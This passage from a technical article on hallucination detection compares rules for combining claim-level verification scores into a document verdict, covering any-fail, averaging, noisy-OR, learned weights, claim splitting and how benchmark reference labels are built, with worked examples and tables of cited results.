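The numeric values assigned to the five verdicts hardly mattered. When Meshkov recalculated the scores with three other sets of values, including evenly spaced ones (1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0), the SummEval correlation stayed between 0.664 and 0.669. Having five levels helped more when the human ratings measured relevance instead of faithfulness. On relevance, the method's correlation was 0.480, compared with 0.411 for Ragas, and reducing the verdicts to yes or no cut it to 0.236.

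Meshkov recommends strict settings for fields such as medicine and finance, but the datasets contain news summaries and casual dialogue. The human ratings are also on a scale, which favours graded scores. The experiment therefore gives little reason to use a lenient setting when one false claim is unacceptable.

### Learning the rule from examples

With enough labelled documents, a developer can fit the weights instead of choosing them. Claims have no fixed identity, since the third claim in one document has nothing to do with the third in another, so a model can't simply learn a weight for each position. It can learn weights for statistics such as the lowest score, the mean score, the number of failed claims and the total number of claims. Logistic regression adds these up in a weighted sum *z* and converts the result into a probability:

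P(hallucinated) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose training a logistic rule gives z = −1 + 1.5 × (failed claims) − 0.1 × (all claims). One failure among five claims gives a hallucination probability of 0.50, while one among twenty gives 0.18. The probability is lower for the longer document because a single failure there is more likely to be the verifier's mistake. Three failures among twenty give 0.82. Unlike any-fail, this rule adjusts for document length, but its weights may fit a pattern that holds only in the training data.

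*HalluCounter* (2025) trains classifiers on entailment, contradiction and neutral scores, but it works with several sampled responses to a query rather than the claims in one document. The number of labels matters too. In *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026) used about ten labelled layouts to combine many imperfect programs that check whether a room or poster matches a description. They warn that logistic regression can assign inaccurate weights with so few examples. Weaver, which also learns from the programs' votes on unlabelled layouts, generally did better than regression or a majority vote. But the programs all judge the same layout, so this is closer to several verifiers checking one claim than to one verifier checking twenty claims.

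*Noisy-OR* is a softer version of any-fail. It assumes that each failed claim has a probability λ of making the document hallucinated, independently of the others. With *m* failed claims,

P(hallucinated) = 1 − (1 − λ)ᵐ.

At λ = 1, noisy-OR is the any-fail rule that Xu and colleagues use. In the audit by Masimov and colleagues, 47% of the failed claims were real hallucinations. Setting λ to that rate gives a document a 0.47 probability of containing a hallucination after one failed claim, 0.72 after two and 0.85 after three, so a cutoff of 0.5 would require at least two failures to flag it. With yes-or-no verdicts and a single λ, noisy-OR is always equivalent to an at-least-*k* rule, and learning λ amounts to choosing *k*.

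It becomes more flexible if λ varies between kinds of failure. Suppose λ is 0.9 for a contradicted claim and 0.3 for a neutral one. At a cutoff of 0.5, one contradiction is enough to flag the document, while neutral claims need two failures (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). Noisy-OR can also use support scores, by replacing each failure with its probability 1 − sᵢ:

P(hallucinated) = 1 − (1 − λ(1 − s₁)) × … × (1 − λ(1 − sₙ)).

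At λ = 1 this is one minus the product of the support scores, so it has the same problems with calibration and dependence as the product rule.

### When only the document has a label

*Multiple-instance learning* trains the claim scorer and the aggregation rule together, without labels for individual claims. It treats a document as a "bag" of instances, here its claims, and the bag is positive (hallucinated) if at least one claim is positive and negative otherwise. During training, the model scores every claim, combines the scores and compares the result with the document's label. If it combines them by taking the most suspicious score, each training step updates the model based only on that claim. Over many documents, the model has to learn which claims distinguish hallucinated documents from faithful ones.

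The clearest recent experiments use tokens (words or word fragments) instead of claims. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (Niu, Haddadi and Pang, 2025) introduced HaMI, which scores the language model's internal state at each token and averages roughly the most suspicious tenth of the scores, a form of rank weighting. On short answers to TriviaQA questions from LLaMA-3.1-8B, HaMI reached an AUROC of 0.897, against 0.890 for a version that always used the last token. On SQuAD, the figures were 0.826 and 0.804.

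HaMI also uses a confidence weight. It samples several answers to each question, measures how consistent they are in meaning, and scales the internal states accordingly. On TriviaQA, this raised the AUROC from 0.854 to 0.897. But the weight is the same for every token in an answer, so it adds information about the whole answer instead of making some parts count more than others.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) found no such benefit on long answers, which had a median length of about 740 tokens. On one model's answers, HaMI scored 0.711 with and without the confidence weight. On another model's answers, it scored 0.663 with the weight and 0.665 without it.

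Fujikawa and Sato also compared maximum and mean pooling. Their detector computes 256 features for each token, takes the maximum or mean of each feature across the answer, and combines the results with learned weights. The maximum did better in all twelve combinations of model and short-answer dataset, by an average of 1.5 to 2.1 AUROC points depending on the model. On long answers, the maximum scored 0.783 and the mean 0.759 for one model, and they tied at 0.739 for the other. The labels may have narrowed the gap on long answers, because an answer counted as hallucinated only if at least 10% of its checked entities were unsupported, and a rule based on a share suits an average better than a maximum.

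The advantage of the maximum also depended on where the detector applied it. When the detector pooled raw internal states before computing features, the maximum did worse than the mean in nine of the twelve short-answer settings. A maximum over learned features also differs from the lowest claim score, because each feature's maximum can come from a different token. These results suggest averaging can hide a local sign of error, but they don't show that any-fail works better on claim verdicts.

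### What SummaC's trained version learns

The trained version of SummaC learns how to combine the evidence for each summary sentence, not how to combine claims into a document verdict. The untrained version keeps only the highest entailment score for each summary sentence, while the trained version uses all the scores, sorted into a histogram. For the first summary sentence in the earlier example, the scores are 0.02, 0.98, 0.43 and 0.00. With five equal bins, the histogram is 2, 0, 1, 0, 1.

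The real system has 50 bins. A small learned layer, which Laban and colleagues call a convolution, turns each sentence's histogram into one score, using the same weights for every sentence. The layer processes one sentence at a time, although its name may suggest that it combines neighbouring sentences. The system then takes a plain average of the sentence scores, as the untrained version does.

Laban and colleagues trained the layer on 10,000 artificial examples with labels for whole summaries. Balanced accuracy across their six datasets rose from 72.1% to 74.4%. It rose from 58.4% to 66.4% on XSumFaith but fell from 70.4% to 64.7% on CoGenSumm. XSum summaries are typically a single sentence, which leaves almost nothing to aggregate across claims, so the gain on XSumFaith must come from better use of the evidence.

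## How does the way a text is split change the result?

SummaC treats each sentence of a summary as one claim. Another detector might split the same sentence into six claims, which would give its aggregation rule six verdicts instead of one. The document verdict may therefore differ for the same text.

In the invented sentence "Anna Holm, a Danish engineer, designed the bridge, which opened in 1974 and carries two railway tracks," only the year is wrong. Here are four ways to split it, with the claims that contain the wrong year in italics.

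- **One claim:** *the whole sentence*.
- **Three claims:** Anna Holm, a Danish engineer, designed the bridge; *the bridge opened in 1974*; the bridge carries two railway tracks.
- **Six separate claims:** Holm is Danish; Holm is an engineer; Holm designed the bridge; *the bridge opened in 1974*; the bridge carries railway tracks; the bridge has two tracks.
- **Six overlapping claims:** Holm is a Danish engineer; Holm designed the bridge; *the bridge opened in 1974*; *Holm's bridge opened in 1974*; *the bridge that opened in 1974 carries railway tracks*; *the bridge that opened in 1974 carries two railway tracks*.

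Suppose the verifier makes no mistakes and gives 0.10 to each claim with the wrong year and 0.95 to every other claim.

| Rule | One claim | Three claims | Six separate | Six overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed claims | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Any-fail | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| At least two failures | Pass | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| Majority | Flag | Pass | Pass | Flag |
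| Supported share | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Geometric mean | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.077 | 0.00009 |

Any-fail gives the same verdict under every split. Splitting the sentence into more separate claims raises the supported share, so a cutoff of 0.8 flags the sentence when it is split into three claims but passes it when it is split into six. Overlapping claims lower the share because four of them contain the wrong year, so even the majority rule flags the sentence.

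Any-fail loses this stability once the verifier makes mistakes, because each extra claim adds another chance of a false alarm. If the verifier wrongly fails 5% of true claims, independently, any-fail would flag a corrected version of the sentence 5% of the time when it is kept as one claim, 14% when it is split into three and 26% when it is split into six. Shorter claims are often easier to check, but to keep the false-alarm rate for the whole sentence at 5%, the error rate per claim would have to fall to 1.7% for three claims and 0.85% for six.

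### One set of texts, several splitters

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) tested seven splitting set-ups on the same biographies, 500 from each of twelve language models. The average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and the average FActScore from 24.1% to 35.3%. The lowest score came from a splitter based on grammatical parsing, which turned a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil". Without that splitter, the scores ranged only from 33.0% to 35.3%.

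The coarsest and finest splitters both scored 33.0%, but the finest produced more than twice as many claims and so more failures, roughly 29 per biography compared with 14. (FActScore penalises short answers, which may have lowered the coarsest splitter's score.) A rule that flags a document after a fixed number of failures would therefore need a different threshold for each splitter.

The share of correct units changes a lot when the units are whole sentences instead of claims. Bouchard and colleagues graded the same Gemini-2.5-Flash biographies both ways and found 72% of claims correct but only 46% of sentences. One wrong detail makes a whole sentence count as wrong, but when claims are graded separately, the other claims in that sentence can still count as correct. The claim figure leaves out subjective claims, so the two are not exactly comparable, but a cutoff of 0.6 would be stricter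 for sentences than for claims.

### RefChecker's comparison

*REFCHECKER* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) compared four unit sizes under one aggregation rule. It checked 2,100 responses from seven language models as whole responses, sentences, sub-sentences (short phrases like FActScore's facts) and triplets (such as a person, a relation and a place). Seven verifiers labelled each unit as entailed, neutral or contradicted, and each response took the worst label among its units.

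Hu, Ru and colleagues measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Averaged over the verifiers, sentences scored about 5 points higher than whole responses, and triplets about 10 points higher. Sub-sentences scored about 3.5 points below sentences. The researchers give overlap between sub-sentences as one reason for the drop, but they didn't test sub-sentences without overlap.

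Human annotators had labelled the triplets, and the reference labels for whole responses appear to come from those labels, which may favour checking by triplet. The comparison also gives little evidence about other rules, because it used only the worst-label rule. Unlike that rule, a supported share or a majority rule lets supported units dilute an unsupported one, so the unit size that worked best here might do worse with those rules.

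### Does splitting help the verifier?

Other experiments with strict rules found smaller gains or none. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a fact-checking model of that name, split claims into atomic facts, typically two to four, and accepted a claim only if the source supported all of them. This made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed effects on specialised fact-checkers. It also required two to four times as much computation.

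In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) varied the splitter, the verifier and the length of the text. They took the harmonic mean of the claim scores and flagged a text if that mean was below 0.5. The next table gives their results on two sets of chatbot answers, FELM (about 67 tokens each) and BingChat (about 352), either unsplit or split with FActScore's method. They treat "supported" as the positive class, so the recall and false-alarm rates in the table are converted from their figures.

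| Answers and verifier | Claims per answer | Recall | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FELM, GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 51.8% | 21.2% | 65.3% |
| FELM, GPT-4o-mini | 8.7 | 68.2% | 52.5% | 57.9% |
| FELM, MiniCheck | 1 | 75.3% | 61.6% | 56.8% |
| FELM, MiniCheck | 8.7 | 31.8% | 19.2% | 56.3% |
| BingChat, GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 54.6% |
| BingChat, GPT-4o-mini | 57.6 | 82.4% | 83.2% | 49.6% |
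| BingChat, MiniCheck | 1 | 81.4% | 76.9% | 52.2% |
| BingChat, MiniCheck | 57.6 | 14.4% | 13.0% | 50.7% |

Splitting made the detector flag far more answers with GPT-4o-mini and far fewer with MiniCheck, even though the rule and cutoff were the same. This is probably partly because the two verifiers used the evidence differently. MiniCheck compared a text with one search result at a time and kept the highest score, so an unsplit answer needed a single page that supported all of it. GPT-4o-mini read the results as a list.

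The harmonic mean may explain the rest. With 57 claims at 0.95, a 58th must score below about 0.018 to bring the mean below 0.5. GPT-4o-mini's scores came from the probability of the word "supported" or "unsupported" in its output, and such probabilities are often close to 0 or 1. A single rejected claim could therefore be enough to flag a long answer, as it is under the any-fail rule. If MiniCheck gave bad claims less extreme scores, the good claims would have outweighed them.

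Hu, Long and Wang explain the mixed results as a trade-off. Let A(whole) and A(part) be the verifier's accuracy on the unsplit text and on its smaller claims, *e* the chance of a retrieval error for one check, and *E* the combined chance of splitting and retrieval errors after the split. Splitting helps if

A(part) × (1 − E) > A(whole) × (1 − e).

Suppose *e* is 0.05 and *E* is 0.20. Splitting helps a weak verifier whose accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.80 (0.64 against 0.57), but hurts a strong one whose accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.90 (0.72 against 0.81). These numbers are illustrative, since Hu, Long and Wang didn't measure *e* or *E*. The formula also treats any error as ruining the result, which suits a strict rule better than an average.

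Some of their results fit this account. On single sentences from WiCE, splitting lowered MiniCheck's balanced accuracy from 80.0% to between 71.1% and 76.8%, depending on the splitter. The weaker AlignScore scored 54.8% without splitting and between 52.2% and 56.9% with it, improving with two of the three splitters.

They also built 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences from BingChat and had GPT-4o split each into a set number of claims. For nine-sentence texts, F1 rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell to 0.62 with nine. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. At every length, the best result came with no more claims than sentences, a much coarser split than FActScore's.

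### More checks or better checks?

Splitting also gives the verifier more attempts, which could raise recall by itself. *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (2026) separates the effect of extra attempts from that of splitting in a related task, checking database queries for errors. Checking each whole query once found 25.1% of the wrong queries. Repeating the whole-query check as many times as there were parts, and combining the verdicts with the same rule, found 34.2%. Checking the parts found 39.9%. About 60% of the gain in recall therefore came from extra attempts. Both whole-query methods passed 88.7% of the correct queries, while checking the parts passed 85.5%, a difference of only two queries.

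Splitting a claim can help or hurt verification, depending partly on whether each sub-claim has its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by 0.0625 on PHEMEPlus, a rumour dataset, when each sub-claim came with its own evidence. Repeating the whole claim's evidence for every sub-claim barely changed F1. On another dataset, MMM-Fact, splitting without matched evidence lowered macro-F1 by 0.0672. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions also hurt verification, mainly because some questions led the model to focus on irrelevant points.

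Splitting a text too little also causes errors. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that verifiers often accepted a claim with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes the same failure and a case where splitting the claim fixed it. But it gives its aggregation rule as majority in one passage and any-refuted in another, so it is unclear which rule produced its results.

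### Claims that go wrong in the splitting

The overlapping bridge claims resemble what real splitters produce. When Wanner, Ebner and colleagues used FActScore's method to split a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees, many of the resulting claims repeated an earlier one and added a detail. If the repeated part is false, every claim that contains it fails, even if the added detail is true. Any-fail still gives the right document verdict, but a reviewer gets several flags for one error, and any rule that counts failures overstates how much is wrong.

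Splitting a text can also remove the context needed to check a claim. Hu, Long and Wang give the example of a sentence about Robert Koch's discovery of the tuberculosis bacterium, which a splitter turned into "The bacterium was discovered in 1882". The claim no longer specifies which bacterium, so a verifier may reject it even though it is true, and under any-fail that one rejection flags the document.

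Lost context can also hide errors. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) describe a claim that the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson won an athletics medal, which a page about another Ann Jansson might seem to support. They tested 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name, and counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's page. Accuracy was 68.7% for bare atomic facts and 73.4% to 76.2% with three methods of restoring context. The verifier still got most unsupported claims wrong, although its accuracy on them rose from 22.4% to between 31.9% and 38.8%.

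Omitted claims are a harder problem because the aggregation rule never receives a verdict on them. Hu, Long and Wang quote a sentence saying that other countries had proved the US drug regulator wrong to withdraw approval of hydroxychloroquine for COVID. The splitter returned "Other countries have proved something" and two background facts, which left out the central assertion. In another case, the splitter turned a statement that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal had founded the World Bank into a claim that they had not. A perfect verifier would pass that claim, so no rule would fail the text because of it.

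Claims lost in splitting limit recall. When Kamoi and colleagues had crowdworkers check how GPT-3.5 split 700 Wikipedia sentences, 92.3% of the splits covered everything in the sentence. If omissions are independent, a ten-sentence document has a 45% chance of a complete split. In the RefChecker tests, GPT-4 extracted 88.6% of the claims in a response and an untuned Mistral model extracted 68.2%. If extractors miss true and false claims equally often and the verifier catches 80% of the false claims it checks, a detector would find a single error 71% of the time with the GPT-4 extractor and 55% with the Mistral one. These figures exclude cases where the detector flags the document only because it wrongly judged a true claim to be false.

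### Repairing the split

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues recommend checking each claim against its original sentence and deleting it if the sentence doesn't support it, though this can't restore claims the splitter omitted. With their finest-grained splitter, the check removed an average of 1.2 claims out of 43.5 per biography. So few claims hardly affect the share of claims that are supported, but under an any-fail rule, a single claim invented by the splitter can get a faithful document flagged.

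*Merging duplicates* corrects some of the overcounting. Bouchard and colleagues use a language model to merge matching claims from several sampled answers, and a detector could do the same within one document. In the bridge example, it would merge "the bridge opened in 1974" with "Holm's bridge opened in 1974". Three of the remaining five claims would still fail, because the two about railway tracks also contain the year. Those two need rewriting so that each adds only its own detail.

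*Restoring context* can undo that work. Gunjal and Durrett found that between 1.7% and 9.6% of rewritten claims, depending on the method, contained unnecessary detail that could make a supported claim fail. If the detail is false and comes from elsewhere in the document, any-fail should flag the document anyway, because the detail is also a separate claim. But a share or majority rule counts the false detail again. If the rewriter adds a detail that isn't in the document, a faithful document can fail under any rule strict enough to act on one failed claim.

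A language model can also review the whole split. Hu, Long and Wang had GPT-4o look for errors in each set of claims and write a better set. On FELM with GPT-4o-mini as verifier, this raised the balanced accuracy of FActScore's method from 57.9% to 67.0%. Balanced accuracy was 65.3% without splitting, so most of the gain was a recovery of accuracy lost by splitting. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) proposes adjusting the size of claims to the verifier, since a fixed splitting policy may struggle when some sentences contain many more facts than others.

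*Combining scores within sentences first* makes the result depend less on the splitter. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) scores triplets by their consistency with other answers from the same model, then gives each sentence the mean or maximum hallucination score of its triplets. The mean is intended for judging overall quality, and the maximum for cases where one invented fact is enough to make the sentence a hallucination.

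If we take the maximum within each sentence, the bridge sentence fails once under all four splits. In a document with nine other sentences, all correct, the share of supported sentences is therefore always 0.90. The share of supported claims would vary with the split. If the other sentences have three claims each, it would be 0.97 when the bridge sentence is split into three claims and 0.88 when it is split into six overlapping ones. Taking the mean within each sentence doesn't remove the effect of the split, because the bridge sentence's mean ranges from 0.10 to 0.81.

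Finer splitting still causes false alarms under this method. At a 5% error rate per claim, 26% of correct six-claim sentences would fail, so a faithful document would have an average sentence share of about 0.74.

Claim verdicts are still useful for correcting errors after a detector has combined them. When Sawczyn and colleagues gave a language model a list of the incorrect facts to correct, factual content rose by 35.5% over their baseline. When they gave it the incorrect sentences instead, the increase was 10.6%.

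## What does the reference label count as a hallucinated document?

Researchers score a detector against gold labels, which are also aggregated. Each document's label combines the judgments of several annotators, usually on several parts of the text.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, show both steps for TRIVIA+, their benchmark of answers to questions about a supplied source. One question asks when the Battle of Gettysburg took place. The answer has three sentences, and the source supports the first (the dates) and the third (that the battle was the turning point of the war). The second puts the casualties at over 50,000, which is not in the source, so annotators labelled it "not mentioned". The whole answer takes the strictest label among its sentences, so it counts as unfaithful.

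An any-fail detector with perfect claim verdicts would match this label. A majority detector with the same verdicts would pass the answer, and the benchmark would count a missed hallucination. A detector therefore scores better if it uses the same rule as the label, whether or not that rule suits its users. Chen and colleagues say they will release the sentence labels so that others can try majority or weighted rules. Under a majority rule, the Gettysburg answer would be labeled faithful, so the majority detector would be correct and the any-fail detector would raise a false alarm.

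A majority vote among annotators settled each sentence's label before the strictest-label step. In the first round, two people labelled each sample, two more joined if they disagreed, and another two joined if fewer than three of the four agreed. For the remaining two thirds of the data, Chen and colleagues removed the weakest annotators and collected three labels per sample. Under the guidelines, annotators had to choose the stricter label when several fit equally well, so some aggregation also happened within each sentence.

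### The rules behind eight datasets

The SummaC benchmark combines six datasets with different kinds of annotation, which Laban and colleagues converted into yes-or-no labels. In SummEval, three annotators rated each summary's consistency from 1 to 5, and a summary counts as consistent only if all three gave it a 5. In FRANK, a summary counts as consistent if a majority of its three annotators found no error. Polytope had one annotator per summary, and any of five types of accuracy error makes a summary inconsistent. The annotators also recorded how severe each error was, but the converted label doesn't depend on it.

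Most of the other datasets label a whole response by its worst part. *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) treats a response in FELM, a set of chatbot answers, as hallucinated if at least one segment is wrong. In *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), annotators marked hallucinated passages, and a response counts as hallucinated if it contains any. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives each summary the worst label found in it. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls a response inaccurate if a single informative claim lacks support in the prompt. It rates language models rather than detectors, and uses language models as judges.

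| Dataset | Combining annotators or judges | Combining parts of the text |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (in SummaC) | One rating below 5 is enough to fail | Each annotator rates the whole summary |
| FRANK (in SummaC) | Majority of three | Any error fails the summary |
| Polytope (in SummaC) | One annotator | Any accuracy error fails the summary |
| FELM | Several annotators, then adjudication | Any wrong segment fails the response |
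| RAGTruth | Two annotators, with a third review if they differ considerably | Any hallucinated passage fails the response |
| TRIVIA+ | Majority vote on each sentence | Strictest sentence label |
| FaithBench | Usually two or three annotators, who discuss disagreements | Worst label in the summary |
| FACTS Grounding | Average over three language-model judges | Any unsupported claim fails the response |

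Reference labels usually combine judgments on parts of the text by any-fail, but the rules for combining annotators' judgments vary. The order of these two steps can decide the outcome, as with the three verifiers that each failed a different claim. If three annotators each object to a different sentence, the summary is faithful under the TRIVIA+ rule and inconsistent under the FRANK rule.

The rule for combining annotators' judgments also affects how many flawed summaries are caught and how many clean ones are mislabeled. Suppose each annotator notices the error in a flawed summary half the time and wrongly objects to 5% of clean ones, independently of the others. If one objection out of three is enough, as in SummEval, 87.5% of the flawed summaries and 14% of the clean ones are labeled "inconsistent". Requiring two objections out of three gives 50% and 0.7%, and using a single annotator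 gives 50% and 5%.

Some datasets record a judgement of the whole response directly. According to *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), HaluEval's annotators answered yes or no to whether a response contained hallucinated information, and listed the passages if it did. Other datasets store claim labels alongside the response label. *OpenFactCheck* (2024) reproduces a record in which a chatbot names Jack Dorsey as the current head of Twitter. Both that claim and the whole response are labelled "false". With records like this, a developer can recompute the response label under another rule and see how much a detector's score depends on the rule.

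### Which errors count?

Two datasets that both use any-fail can still give the same document different verdicts, because they count different things as errors. FaithBench has three grades of hallucination: unwanted, questionable (people may disagree about it) and benign (unsupported by the source but sensible and acceptable to readers). If only unwanted hallucinations count, 39% of GPT-4o's summaries in the benchmark are hallucinated. Adding questionable ones raises the figure to 52%, and adding benign ones as well raises it to 66%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks fourth of ten models under the narrowest definition and seventh under the widest, since many of its additions are benign. These rates apply only to hard cases, because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which existing detectors gave different verdicts. When they test detectors, they count unwanted and questionable hallucinations but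 not benign ones.

In RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues attached an extra mark to unsupported passages that may still be true, which make up 13.5% of the 14,289 hallucinated passages. Another 11.5% count as hallucinated because a model describing a business from structured records treated an empty field as a "no". These make up 209 of GPT-4's 354 hallucinated passages in that task, so a developer who considers this reading harmless would remove 59% of the 354. A response's label would change only if it had no other hallucinated passage. The extra marks make it possible to check this.

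A label can also depend on how confident an answer sounds. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition for hallucination detectors, treats a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty as an error but not a hallucination. A detector that checks only whether the claims are correct would flag that answer and lose a point. The mismatch is reversed in FACTS Grounding, where the final score counts a response as inaccurate if it evades the user's request, even when the source supports every word.

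Clear reference answers make labels much more consistent. The two annotators in *Halluscoring 2026* compared responses with verified answers, and their Cohen's kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model tested. In TRIVIA+, where sources are up to 94,000 characters long, a similar measure, Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.46. Annotators can also agree on a document but disagree about its parts. The two RAGTruth annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of passages.

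### Strict and graded targets

Some researchers compare detectors with a human score instead of a yes-or-no label. The score may be a rating from 1 to 5 or the share of facts that people found supported, as in FActScore. Laban and colleagues converted SummEval's ratings to yes-or-no labels, whereas Meshkov's experiments on adjustable strictness measured correlation with the ratings themselves. A summary rated 5, 5 and 4 averages 4.67, but the converted label puts it in the same class as one rated 1, 1 and 1.

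The invented example below scores five documents, each with five claims, against both kinds of target. Every claim in the second document is true, but the claims are worded differently from the source and the verifier assigns them lower confidence.

| Document | Claim scores | True supported share | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | five at 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| B | four at 0.75, one at 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
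| C | four at 0.97, one at 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| D | two at 0.97, three at 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| E | five at 0.15 | 0.0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With a strict label, C, D and E are hallucinated and A and B are faithful. The minimum gives all three hallucinated documents lower scores than both faithful ones, so its AUROC is 1. The mean scores C, which contains an invented claim, above B, so it correctly ranks five of the six pairs of hallucinated and faithful documents, for an AUROC of 0.83.

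If the target is instead the true supported share, a good score should rank documents with higher shares first. Nine pairs of documents have different shares. The mean orders eight of these pairs correctly and the minimum orders six, because the minimum ranks C, D and E in reverse. Their lowest scores are all poor, and the small differences between those scores are unrelated to how many claims are false.

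Which rule performs better depends on the reference label, even when the documents and the verifier stay the same. If the label is the share of a document's claims that are supported, averaging has an advantage because, with perfect claim verdicts, it reproduces the label exactly, while any-fail can only return 0 or 1. The advantage is weaker when people rate the whole text, since a low score may be a reaction to one terrible error. Averaging still has some advantage there because a rating scale allows for "mostly accurate" and any-fail does not.

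### Errors that annotators miss

Under a strict label, one overlooked sentence can reverse the label of a whole document. If the annotator misses the only false claim in a summary, an any-fail detector that finds that claim is scored as raising a false alarm.

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) measured how often this happens in chatbot answers to medical questions. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers first labelled the answers section by section. Of 1,741 sections with claims, they disagreed on 402 and unanimously found an error in 6. GPT-5 also checked the sections. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers then separately reviewed 834 sections, in nearly all of which the annotators had disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. The experts found errors in 692 of these, and the fact-checkers in 596. An individual first-pass annotator had found only about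 20% of the sections that contained errors according to the reviewed labels.

GPT-5's precision was 2% against the unanimous first-pass labels and 90% after either kind of review. This jump somewhat overstates the effect of review, because the first figure excludes every section on which annotators disagreed, and because reviewers had checked GPT-5's own flags, which gives it an advantage over a detector whose extra flags nobody reviewed. In fresh runs without that advantage, its median precision was still 81% to 82%. The comments that came with the flags may also have swayed reviewers. In 65% of judgements, the experts found an error before reading the comments, and in another 20% they found one after reading them.

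Ratings of whole answers miss errors too. The correlation between the first-pass accuracy ratings and the share of sections with errors was only −0.39. Most answers with three or more sections and the highest possible average rating still had an error in at least one section. A benchmark that used those ratings as gold labels would penalise an any-fail detector for finding these errors.

The problem also appears in MedExpert, another set of medical answers. Cecil and Freedman took sections that GPT-5 had flagged but the original annotators had not, and experts upheld 51 of the 65 flags (78%). Some of those errors fell outside MedExpert's own definition, which focuses on clinical harm, so not all of them were annotator oversights.

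Errors that annotators miss can also change which rule appears best. Suppose a perfect verifier checks a set of documents in which 100 have one false claim each, another 100 have three each, and the rest are faithful. Any-fail flags all 200 hallucinated documents, while a rule that needs two failures flags only the 100 with three false claims. If annotators notice each false claim independently with probability *r*, a document with *k* false claims gets the label "hallucinated" with probability 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

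| Share of false claims that annotators notice | Any-fail: precision | Any-fail: F1 | Two failures: precision | Two failures: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

When annotators notice only 20% of errors, roughly the rate Cecil and Freedman found for individual annotators, the two-failure rule has a higher F1 than any-fail, even though any-fail makes no mistakes and the two-failure rule misses half of the hallucinated documents. Annotators are more likely to notice something wrong in a document with several errors, so incomplete labels favour rules that require several failures.

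Annotators can also mark true sentences as hallucinated, and under a strict label these mistakes add up across a document, just as a verifier's do under any-fail. If 2% of true sentences are still mislabeled after voting, and the errors are independent, about a third of clean 20-sentence documents will be labeled "hallucinated". A detector that correctly passes these documents will be scored as missing hallucinations. In the TRIVIA+ project, an individual annotator was right about 77% of the time after training, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time.

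Many apparent false alarms are real hallucinations, as in the cardiology audit by Masimov and colleagues, where two independent verifiers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.505). A developer therefore needs to recheck a sample of the flags that the gold labels reject. If measured precision is 0.60 and the recheck finds that half of the supposed false alarms are real hallucinations, the corrected precision is about 0.80. Correcting recall would also require checking documents that both the detector and the annotators passed.

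### Labels made by language models

Language models are cheaper than annotators, but they miss errors too. Jacovi and colleagues compared their judges with human labels on about 400 responses. With the prompts they selected, GPT-4o accepted 32% of the responses that people had marked inaccurate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 45% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 56%. Claude's results depended heavily on the prompt. It accepted 73% of the inaccurate responses with a response-level prompt and 21% with a span-level one, though with the span-level prompt it also rejected more of the accurate responses (22% against 7%). *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version of the benchmark, which gives the tested models the same prompts but uses new judges.

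Labels from a language model can also inflate the score of a detector that makes the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues had a model label TRIVIA+, and its labels matched the human ones on 74.9% of the answers. A detector that used the same prompt with a few added examples had an F1 of 0.692 against the human labels and 0.929 against the model's. Flipping 15% of the human labels at random lowered its F1 to 0.613.

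## What happens when only the rule is changed?

Researchers can isolate the effect of an aggregation rule by scoring the claims once and combining the scores in several ways. Averaging performed best in three such comparisons published between 2021 and 2026, and judging a text by its worst claim performed best in a fourth. Which rule performs best depends heavily on the target each comparison used.

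### Long answers

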